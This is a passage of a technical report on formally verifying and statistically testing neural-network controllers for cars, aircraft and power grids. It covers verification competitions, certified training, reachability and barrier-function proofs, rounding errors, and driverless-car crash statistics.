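Eleven teams entered the competition, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple program that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases solved 1,551, so nearly half of the instances did not need the most advanced methods.

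The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On a set of much smaller image classifiers that the organisers chose for being hard to verify, the same tool solved only 38 of 60 instances. For networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

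The competition also exposed errors in the tools. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN made one such error, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94. Wrong answers can also go undetected. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of an image benchmark on which no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so false proofs might not have been caught.

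Rounding can also make a proof unreliable, because proofs usually treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation. On 50 instances involving adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so they disagreed on at least one instance. Neither lost points, because the rules accept a counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 and do not treat an opposing proof as wrong. Engineers can avoid depending on such cases by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

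### Why local robustness is weaker than safety

Many of the image benchmarks concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if changing each input value by at most a small amount ε never changes its decision. This helps protect against sensor noise, but only for inputs close to those that somebody chose to check. For example, if a controller has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and engineers prove robustness for changes of up to 0.01, each proof covers a box with sides of 0.02, or 3.2 billionths of the input space. A million boxes that do not overlap would cover about 0.3% of it.

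A robust network can also make the wrong decision. For example, a collision-avoidance network could dangerously advise "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead, and keep doing so when the readings change slightly. The ACAS Xu properties are stronger because they specify which advice is acceptable throughout a region of encounters.

Proofs over a whole operating range currently exist for much smaller networks than proofs of local robustness do. In the cersyve benchmark, verification tools must prove conditions over every state of a simple control system. One tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 12 instances, but the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and the systems had at most six state variables.

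A power-grid benchmark in the competition also covers only small changes around known demand patterns. Its networks predict generator settings from demand, and the tools must check whether any such change can lead to settings that violate a grid limit by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances, with 62 proofs and six counterexamples. The proofs do not cover a day with a substantially different pattern of demand.

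### Training a network that is easier to verify

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training reduces the network's errors on individual examples. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs in a box around each example, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong output. This favours weights for which the bounds are tight.

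Certified training reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct answer for 66.0% would survive changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the first network classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14%, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

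*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies, lists integrating verification with training, scalability, and limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps. The power-flow study by Giraud and colleagues addresses the first two in simulation.

### Power flow on grids of up to 793 buses

Grid operators solve the AC optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without violating limits on voltages, lines and generators. The equations are nonlinear and slow to solve, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the solution. Giraud and colleagues trained networks for four standard test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses (the connection points of a grid). They wanted bounds that hold for every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, a far larger range than small changes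 around one demand pattern.

One study compared two designs. A "power network" predicts each generator's active power and voltage, and a conventional solver then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. This is 40 to 140 times as fast as solving the full problem. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gives the currents and power flows. This is 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as solving the full problem. All the networks came within about 4% of the optimal cost on average.

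The verifier could only check whether violations stayed below a given value, so the researchers used binary search to bound the worst violation. A proof lowered the upper end of the search range, and a counterexample raised the lower end. A timeout also raised the lower end but left the last proved upper limit unchanged, so the final figure is a sound upper bound, though it may be loose. Each search had 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 on the larger ones.

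For half of the networks, the researchers also added CROWN bounds to the training penalty, which required linear bounds for the grid equations. They replaced the square root in the formula for current magnitude with the larger part plus 0.414 times the smaller, which is never too low. For a current with real part 3 and imaginary part 4, this gives 5.24 instead of the exact value of 5. They introduced the voltage and current penalties first and the generator penalties later, because tighter voltage and current ranges give tighter bounds on their products, which determine power.

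The table shows the proved bound on the worst violation, first with ordinary training and then with the added penalty. Voltages and generator outputs are in per unit, meaning multiples of a reference value. For voltage, the reference is the nominal voltage.

| | 57 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses | 793 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power network** | | | | |
| Generator active power | 2.4 → 1.3 | 6.1 → 1.1 | 29.7 → 16.5 | 38.9 → 4.1 |
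| Generator voltage | 1.1 → 0.02 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 2.3 → 0.10 | 2.8 → 0.09 |
| Training hours | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.75 → 0.67 | 1.72 → 1.55 |
| **Voltage network** | | | | |
| Generator active power | 68.9 → 0.73 | 71.0 → 2.3 | 171.9 → 17.2 | 3,820 → 4.7 |
| Generator reactive power | 63.1 → 3.9 | 69.3 → 2.5 | 314.3 → 9.2 | 3,559 → 6.7 |
| Line flow | 11.0 → 0.00 | 8.3 → 0.61 | 5.3 → 0.71 | 38.3 → 2.1 |
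| Voltage at any bus | 3.4 → 0.13 | 1.3 → 0.38 | 2.7 → 0.37 | 53 → 0.35 |
| Training hours | 1.39 → 1.55 | 1.33 → 1.51 | 5.94 → 7.95 | 19.88 → 28.32 |

The penalty reduced every bound, often by a factor of ten or more, and lengthened training by at most 42%. Giraud and colleagues describe the result as the first complete verification of all operational limits for large networks of this type. They bounded every limit for the voltage networks, but in the table only the bounds for line flows on the 57-bus grid and generator voltages on the 118-bus grid reach zero. For the other limits, the proof does not rule out violations. On the 793-bus grid, a bound of 0.35 means that a bus with an upper limit of 1.05 could have a predicted voltage of 1.40. The researchers accept that this may be too high for operational use. They note that operators can cap a generator's setting, whereas voltages and line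 flows follow from the physics.

Much of the improvement may be in the bounds rather than in the networks' behaviour. On the 793-bus grid, adding the penalty to training cut the proved bound on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35, but the largest violation among 5,000 test cases rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The largest violation of a generator's active power limit hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.76. Giraud and colleagues interpret the tighter bounds as a sign that the network has learned the feasible solutions more precisely. The test cases don't show this, though rarer cases may have improved. For the penalised network, the true worst voltage violation is between 0.05 and 0.35.

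The two designs also differ in what a proof covers. The power network's solver produces a state in which supply and demand balance, but it works by repeated approximation, and CROWN cannot pass bounds through such a solver. The proofs therefore cover only the generator settings. In tests on the 300-bus grid, the settings from the penalised power network overloaded a line by up to 1.77 per unit, and there is no proven limit on how large the overload could be.

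The proofs for the voltage network cover every limit, but they apply only to the voltages it predicts. On the 793-bus grid, the penalised network's predictions matched the active load at individual buses to only 84.9% on average, down from 89.5% with ordinary training. The real grid has to serve the actual load, so its voltages would differ from the predicted ones. Engineers would have to bound that difference before they could rely on the proof to protect equipment.

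## How can the controller and the physical system be proved safe together?

A proof about a neural network covers a single decision, but a series of commands that each look acceptable can still end in a collision. To rule that out, engineers have to analyse the controller and the physical system together as a closed loop.

### Reachability analysis

The most direct method computes the reachable set, which contains every state the controller and physical system together can enter from given starting states within a given time. If the set contains no forbidden state, the system is safe for that long. Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains it. If the larger set includes a forbidden state, the result is inconclusive.

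Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 benchmarks, one of which is adaptive cruise control. Two cars drive in the same lane. Each has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which change as follows (a prime marks a rate of change):

> x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

Here c is the commanded acceleration, which the car approaches with a lag of about half a second, and the last term is air drag. The car in front starts at 32 to 32.2 metres per second and brakes with c = −2. The car behind starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets its c every 0.1 seconds. The gap starts at 79 to 100 metres. For five seconds it must not fall below the safe distance of 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the car behind.

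A reachability tool checks this in 50 rounds, each covering 0.1 seconds of driving. In each round it bounds the network's output over all the states the cars could be in, using methods such as CROWN's linear bounds. It then computes a set containing every motion that could follow while the command stays constant, and checks that the cars keep the safe distance throughout. The states at the end of one round are the starting states for the next. After the first round, the gap lies between about 79.2 and 100.2 metres.

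Errors build up from round to round. If a tool stored only a range for the gap and a separate range for the braking command, it would have to allow for a car that is close to the one in front but brakes as if it were far away, a combination the network would never produce. Such impossible combinations enlarge the set, and the next round starts from the enlarged set. Tools therefore try to preserve the link between state and command. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials with an interval added to cover the approximation error.

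All four tools proved the cruise-control property, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds, but the proof is weak evidence that the network brakes when it should. A car that held 30.2 metres per second and ignored the braking car ahead would also pass, because even in the worst case the gap after five seconds is about 67 metres, and the safe distance at that speed is 52.3 metres. Its gap would fall below the safe distance before the seventh second.

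### Harder benchmarks

The table gives the results on some of the other benchmarks, with times in seconds. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.12 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | violated |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | undecided | – |
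| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | not proved | – |
| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 33 |

The quadrotor, a small drone described by 12 state variables, must climb to a set altitude and stay there. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces to prove that it does. JuliaReach could prove it when each starting position and velocity lay within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4. Because there are six such variables, this smaller set of starting states has a trillionth of the original volume.

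In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches another craft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed reachable set grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting states probably add to the problem, because the fastest has a speed of 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, leaving almost no room for over-approximation. JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting velocities.

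In the navigation task, where a robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, the training method greatly affected verification time. The standard controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the robust controller, the researchers updated the weights using whole sets of nearby states, much as certified training does for a network on its own. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. Engineers who plan to prove a controller safe therefore have good reason to consider the proof when they choose a training method.

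Frequent control also makes proofs harder. A controller that balances a pole on a moving cart acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so error accumulates over 500 steps. To prove that the controller works, CORA had to reduce each starting range to 40% of its width, which left 2.6% of the original volume.

Each network has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the verdicts have hardly changed, although JuliaReach has become several times faster on some benchmarks.

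### When the verdict depends on the model

The tools gave conflicting results on the single pendulum, a simple system. The pendulum starts tilted by 1 to 1.175 radians, and a network must bring the tilt into the range of 0 to 1 radian within half a second and keep it there until the end of the first second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the network does this. Immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches the range too late.

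The results conflict because the models differ slightly, not because anyone made a mistake. The benchmark specifies that the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. Immrax cannot represent this, so its developers assumed that the network reacts continuously. The same network is safe in one model and unsafe in the other. Digital controllers sample their inputs, so the three proofs are more relevant to a real pendulum. Immrax's 0.12-second proof for cruise control also assumes a continuously reacting network, so it covers a slightly different car from the one in the benchmark.

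The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark depends on a model of the pilot. An aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second, and must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds. Networks based on ACAS X issue an advisory every second, and most advisories leave the pilot a choice of accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach used two simplified pilot models, one that always picks the middle option and one that always picks the option that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

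At 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed clear with both pilots. At 22.5, it stayed clear only with the pilot who picks the middle option. At the two faster rates, the tools found violations with both. But those violations are weak evidence about the networks. The model limits upward acceleration to a third of gravity. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds even if it immediately accelerates upward at that limit, so no advisory could have satisfied the specification from there. The positive results are limited too, because a real pilot may respond differently from one second to the next.

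### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A reachability proof expires at the end of its time horizon, and the car that passes for five seconds but fails before seven shows why that matters. A proof for unlimited time needs a region that the system never leaves, and a barrier function B marks such a region by its sign. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is at least zero in every starting state.
- B is negative in every forbidden state.
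- If B is at least zero now, it is still at least zero after the next step, whatever the disturbance.

Together, these conditions keep the system out of every forbidden state, and nobody has to compute where it actually goes.

Braking provides an example. Let d be the gap to a vehicle that drives at constant speed, v the speed at which the car behind is closing in on it, and 6 metres per second squared the available braking. Consider the function:

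> B = d − v²/12

Under full braking, the gap and the term v²/12 both shrink at rate v. The first change lowers B and the second raises it equally, so B stays constant until the two speeds match. If B is at least zero when braking starts, the gap never becomes negative, so the cars do not collide. For the car following a lorry at 70 metres and 30 metres per second, B drops from 70 to −5 the moment the lorry stops.

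A Lyapunov function is used to prove stability rather than safety. It works like a measure of energy that always decreases. For a system that moves from state x to state g(x) at each step, Li and colleagues require a function V that is zero at the desired operating point and positive everywhere else, with V(g(x)) less than V(x) except at that point. For example, if a controller reduces a grid's frequency error by a fifth at every step, the squared error is a Lyapunov function because it falls by 36% each time.

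Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in 1892. It proves that an operating point is stable by finding a Lyapunov function for it. Mattenet and Jungers (2023) note in *A categorical view on the converse Lyapunov theorem* that every stable operating point has such a function, so if engineers cannot find one for a stable system, they have missed one that exists.

A suitable function is hard to write by hand for a loop that contains a neural network, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate, as in Abate's neural proofs. They sample states and adjust the weights until the conditions hold at all of them. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN then checks the conditions over a whole box of states, treating the plant, the controller and the certificate as one function to bound. If it finds a state where a condition fails, the researchers add that state to the training data and train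 again. They stop when the verifier finds no more failures.

Two details limit what such a check proves about stability. Near the operating point, V(x) and V(g(x)) are both almost zero, and a verifier that uses approximate bounds cannot separate them. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. In their example, V must shrink by 10% per step, with a tolerance of one millionth, which guarantees that V falls to about 0.00001 but not that it reaches zero. The check also covers only states inside the box, and V could decrease at every step while the state moves out of it. The guarantee therefore holds only for starting states from which the system cannot leave the box unless V rises.

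Engineers can also use barrier functions during operation, to filter the commands of a controller that nobody has proved safe.

### Proofs without a time limit

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) notes that verified barrier functions for neural controllers in continuous time had not progressed beyond simple linear controllers. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a safety proof that people have already written for a family of controllers and shows that the network belongs to that family, so it does not need to learn a certificate.

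The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that mix computer decisions with physical motion. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of the program α. In simplified form, the cruise-control theorem is:

> safe start → [(choose an acceleration; drive for at most T seconds)*] gap > 0

The star means that the two steps in brackets repeat any number of times, so the theorem has no time limit. The first step is a control envelope, which lists the permitted actions without choosing among them. Full braking is always permitted, but any other acceleration is permitted only if the car could still brake in time afterwards. With 6 metres per second squared of braking, a closing speed of 20 metres per second and T = 0.1 seconds, a car needs 33.3 metres to stop under full braking, but it needs a gap of 36 metres before it may accelerate at 2 metres per second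 squared.

People prove the theorem once, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The tool ModelPlex then converts the envelope into an arithmetic formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. After that, only the network needs checking. If its action satisfies the formula in every state that the proof covers, the guarantee applies to the network for unlimited time.

The remaining question is harder than those in verification competitions because the formula contains terms such as v², while standard tools accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight segments and pass the resulting linear questions to a standard tool. Some of the counterexamples it finds are artefacts of the straight segments, but an exact solver can discard these quickly because a ReLU network is linear within each counterexample region. They also split the problem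 carefully, which produced about 19,000 separate questions in their aircraft study, compared with up to 39 trillion that naive rewriting could have produced.

On cruise control, the method took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a network safe or to list all its counterexamples. The guarantee has no time limit and covers every state from which the car can still avoid a crash. But it assumes that the vehicle in front never changes speed, whereas in ARCH-COMP that vehicle brakes. Engineers could also write an envelope for a braking vehicle, but they would first have to prove that envelope safe.

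The aircraft study covers the networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with 270 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them, one for each possible previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". They assumed an intruder in level flight and considered height differences of up to 8,000 feet. The networks that take over after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing on an earlier advisory when the network advises a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Having two safe networks does not make the whole system safe, because each advisory determines which network runs next.

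In another study, a network trained to steer an airship in gusty wind performed very well on average. But an attempt to prove it safe showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because rare gusts could make it fail.

### Rounding errors

Rounding can make proofs about the closed loop unreliable, as it can proofs about a network. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show that even a tiny error can invalidate a correct proof. Their example is a robot that can only move towards a wall. Before each step of T seconds, it chooses a speed v of at least zero such that the distance it will travel, Tv, is no more than its distance from the wall. With exact arithmetic, it never hits the wall. But once it touches the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and if rounding turns zero into a slightly positive number, the robot crashes. Stopping earlier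 only postpones the problem, because the same small error can recur at every step. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem, because it can then undo an error.

The cruise-control envelope from 2024 had a similar flaw. It allowed a car to approach until only full braking could prevent a crash, and it relied on full braking producing exactly the expected deceleration. In the braking example, B stays constant if the car brakes at exactly 6 metres per second squared. If the car brakes at 5.99, B falls slowly, so a car that starts with B at zero will collide, even if only gently.

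Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope to leave a margin and proved the new version safe. They treat the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then picks the worst error within a stated bound. A network is safe if its choices win this game from every state the proof covers. For a network with 256 ReLUs, they proved safety for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with two minutes for exact arithmetic.

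The last step is to generate code that respects the bound. The tool Daisy chose the number of digits for each variable and produced a program for a small chip in about an hour and a half. However, the program's rounding error is allowed to reach the full bound of 1.0, so the proof leaves no margin for brakes that respond imprecisely. To cover both sources of error, engineers would have to divide the bound between them.

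When a network chooses among a few fixed actions, such as braking, coasting and accelerating, there are always states where two options score almost equally and rounding can change the decision. Calculating with more digits cannot prevent this, so the proof has to show that both options are safe wherever the decision could change. The researchers did this for a cruise-control network with errors of up to 0.01 and for the two aircraft networks that had passed in 2024.

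### Many controllers at once

A feeder with a thousand batteries and heat pumps has thousands of state variables, far too many for any of these methods to handle in one piece. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the work. Each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, express the proof for one component as two implications:

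If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe. If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

Engineers then check the wiring. The guarantees of the components, together with what is known about the outside world, must imply every component's assumption.

Suppose two neighbourhoods share a substation whose voltage is 1.00 − 0.005(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their loads in megawatts. Each neighbourhood's controller guarantees a load of at most 3 megawatts, provided that the voltage is at least 0.97. When both meet this guarantee, the voltage is at least 1.00 − 0.005 × 6 = 0.97, as they assumed. The argument is sound, although it looks circular, because the step from loads to voltage depends only on the present state. If the loads and the voltage are acceptable now, every assumption holds now, so the next states are also acceptable, and the same reasoning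 applies to every later step. The proof for each controller does not depend on how the other one works.

Two systems that are stable separately can be unstable when connected. For example, take x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = −y + 2x. Each returns to zero if the other stays at zero, but when they are connected and start from x = y = 1, both grow without limit.

Capucci and Myers therefore use a type of Lyapunov function that accounts for inputs. Its rate of change must satisfy:

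> V′ ≤ α(input) − κ(V)

Both α and κ are zero at zero and increase from there. A large input can push V up, but the decay strengthens as V grows. For the system x′ = −x + a with input a, V = x² satisfies V′ ≤ a² − V. If |a| never exceeds 0.1, V settles to at most 0.01, so x settles to within about 0.1 of zero.

Now let x feed a second system, y′ = −y + x, with W = y² and W′ ≤ V − W. Adding the inequalities for V and W gives only (V + W)′ ≤ a² − W, which doesn't show that x settles, because the second system's input term V cancels the first system's decay term −V. Doubling V keeps some of that decay and gives (2V + W)′ ≤ 2a² − V − W. Capucci and Myers keep track of this decay with a quantity they call slack, and a combination of stable components is provably stable only if enough slack remains.

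They also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a detailed one, as long as every motion of the detailed model corresponds to a motion of the simplified one. This would let engineers verify a coarse model of a feeder and apply the result to the full network. The work is purely mathematical so far, and they leave practical tools for later.

### A thousand agents on one feeder

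Learning methods for such feeders are more advanced than the proofs. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained 1,000 agents to run home devices on a standard 123-bus test feeder. The agents control 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators, and each agent has its own neural network with 16 hidden neurons. Each receives eight local quantities, including the electricity price, the state of its device and the voltage at its connection. The agents do not communicate during operation. PSAL Oxford lists the method among the outputs of the *ARIA SAGEflex* research project.

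GradMAP's agents learn to cooperate during training, in a simulator that computes the voltages on all three phases of the feeder. GradMAP differentiates the power-flow equations to calculate how much a change in each home's power would reduce a voltage violation, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would treat the simulator as a black box and discover by trial and error which homes cause the problem. Training minimizes the total cost plus a penalty for violations, and the penalty's weight rises as long as violations persist. Because the derivatives take a lot of computation, the method reuses each set for 80 updates and discourages the agents' outputs from moving far from the point where the derivatives are accurate. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card.

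The software clips every network output to the range from −1 to 1 and scales it to the device's rating, so no power command can exceed that rating, whatever the network has learned. A battery's stored energy also stays between empty and full, but only if the battery hardware stops charging or discharging by itself at those limits, as the model assumes.

The voltage limits have no such protection. Training accounts for them only through the penalty, and the evidence on how well the agents keep to them comes from simulation. On one day not used in training, agents trained without the penalty raised the voltage to 1.086, 0.036 above the limit of 1.05. Agents trained with the penalty exceeded the limit by at most 0.0095, but the day's costs were 6% higher. Over 31 test days, GradMAP cost about 12% less than a simple fixed strategy, and its violations were among the smallest of the methods compared,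 though not zero. PSAL Oxford's *Power Systems Control* describes the policies as "safe", which is more than these results support.

The evidence for other learned grid controllers also comes from testing. The agent in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) broke its voltage limits in 0.05% of test cases, by at most 0.4% of nominal voltage. That is a better record, but it too covers only the cases tested.

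The individual networks in GradMAP are small enough for current verifiers, but the feeder that connects them is an obstacle to a proof. Each agent currently guarantees only that its power stays within a range. This is too weak for an assume-guarantee argument, because the agents trained without the penalty stayed within the same ranges and still pushed the voltage to 1.086. Each agent would have to guarantee something stronger, for example that a generator reduces its output whenever the voltage at its own connection exceeds 1.04. Engineers could check that condition one network at a time, and would then have to prove that a thousand agents meeting such conditions together keep the whole feeder within its limits.

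## What can testing and statistics show where no proof exists?

The proofs for cars, aircraft and grids start from a few measurements, such as a gap, a speed or a voltage. A driverless train that must stop before it reaches anyone on the track starts from camera images, and a single high-definition image contains about six million numbers. To prove that the train's neural network detects people, engineers would need a rule that defines which patterns of pixels show a person. Nobody can write that rule, because people crouch, carry umbrellas, stand half hidden behind signal posts and appear through rain on the lens, so engineers train the network on examples instead.

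Engineers can prove local robustness around a labelled image, but the next image from the track will almost certainly lie outside every region they have checked. For networks that read cameras, radar or laser scanners, they therefore turn to measurement and statistics, as the German project safe.trAIn did for driverless regional trains. How much this evidence can support depends on how rare a failure has to be.

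### The 3/N rule

Suppose a system has run for N hours without failing. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of such a clean record is:

> P(no failure in N hours) = e^(−λN)

When the failure rate λ is 3/N per hour, the probability of N hours without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/N, but the record supports no lower figure at that confidence level. For example, 3,000 clean hours support a rate of at most one failure per 1,000 hours. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

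In civil aviation, a common target is at most one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ flight hours, and standards in other sectors set comparable targets through integrity levels. Demonstrating that rate by testing requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but if each of the 40,000 daily train journeys in Germany lasted an hour and used the same software, it would still take about 205 years, and any change to the software would restart it.

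Ricky Butler and George Finelli gave a classic statement of this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that redundancy does not remove the limit. If a camera misses one obstacle in 10,000 and a radar misses one in 100,000, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a billion only if their errors are independent. Both could miss an oddly shaped obstacle, and showing that such cases are rare enough takes as much testing as before.

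Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by asking what a record without failures implies about future reliability. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give the system a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. After a year of testing without a failure, the chance of a second year without one is only one half. To be confident of a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, an assessor needs strong reasons beyond the test record, such as a proof or a very simple design.

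The benchmark for road vehicles is less demanding. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate of American drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is roughly three per ten million hours, or 300 times the aviation target. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Measuring their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly a hundred deaths.

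### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has nearly covered the first of those distances. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of people who drive in the same places. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. For the human benchmark, it divides the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that passenger vehicles drove. It raises the benchmark for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32% of them. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same approach in an earlier peer-reviewed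 study for the company, *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type*.

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. This difference is too large to be luck, because the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.029 such crashes per million miles, and the human benchmark is 0.21.

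The improvement varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, but they had 88 rear-end crashes where human drivers would have had 169. In most of those 88, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers do, but that other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often.

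Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) are independent of Waymo but had to use its mileage figures. They read the reports on 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. After exclusions, 64 crashes involved a driverless Waymo over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Insurance claims also support the company's result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

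The size of the reduction still depends on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its best result among the cities with the most miles, but an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets its cars use, while the IIHS study included Oakland and other surrounding areas, where driving may be less risky.

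Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars damaged only property, compared with 55% of the other crashes. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Teoh and colleagues add that a car is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

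Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a significant comparison. Even if there had been no deaths, the 3/N rule would give an upper bound of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the human rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to 2024, but with only 50 million miles, the upper bound is 6 per 100 million, more than four times the human rate.

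Waymo's software also changed during the count. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions. Waymo answers that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Its results have been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to today's 82%. But a bad release could barely change a long-run average. If one version doubled the injury crash rate for ten million miles, it would add about seven crashes to a total of about 180.

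Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes these companies by comparing the mix of crash types, which shows what kinds of crashes their cars have but not how often they crash.

### Closed freeway lanes

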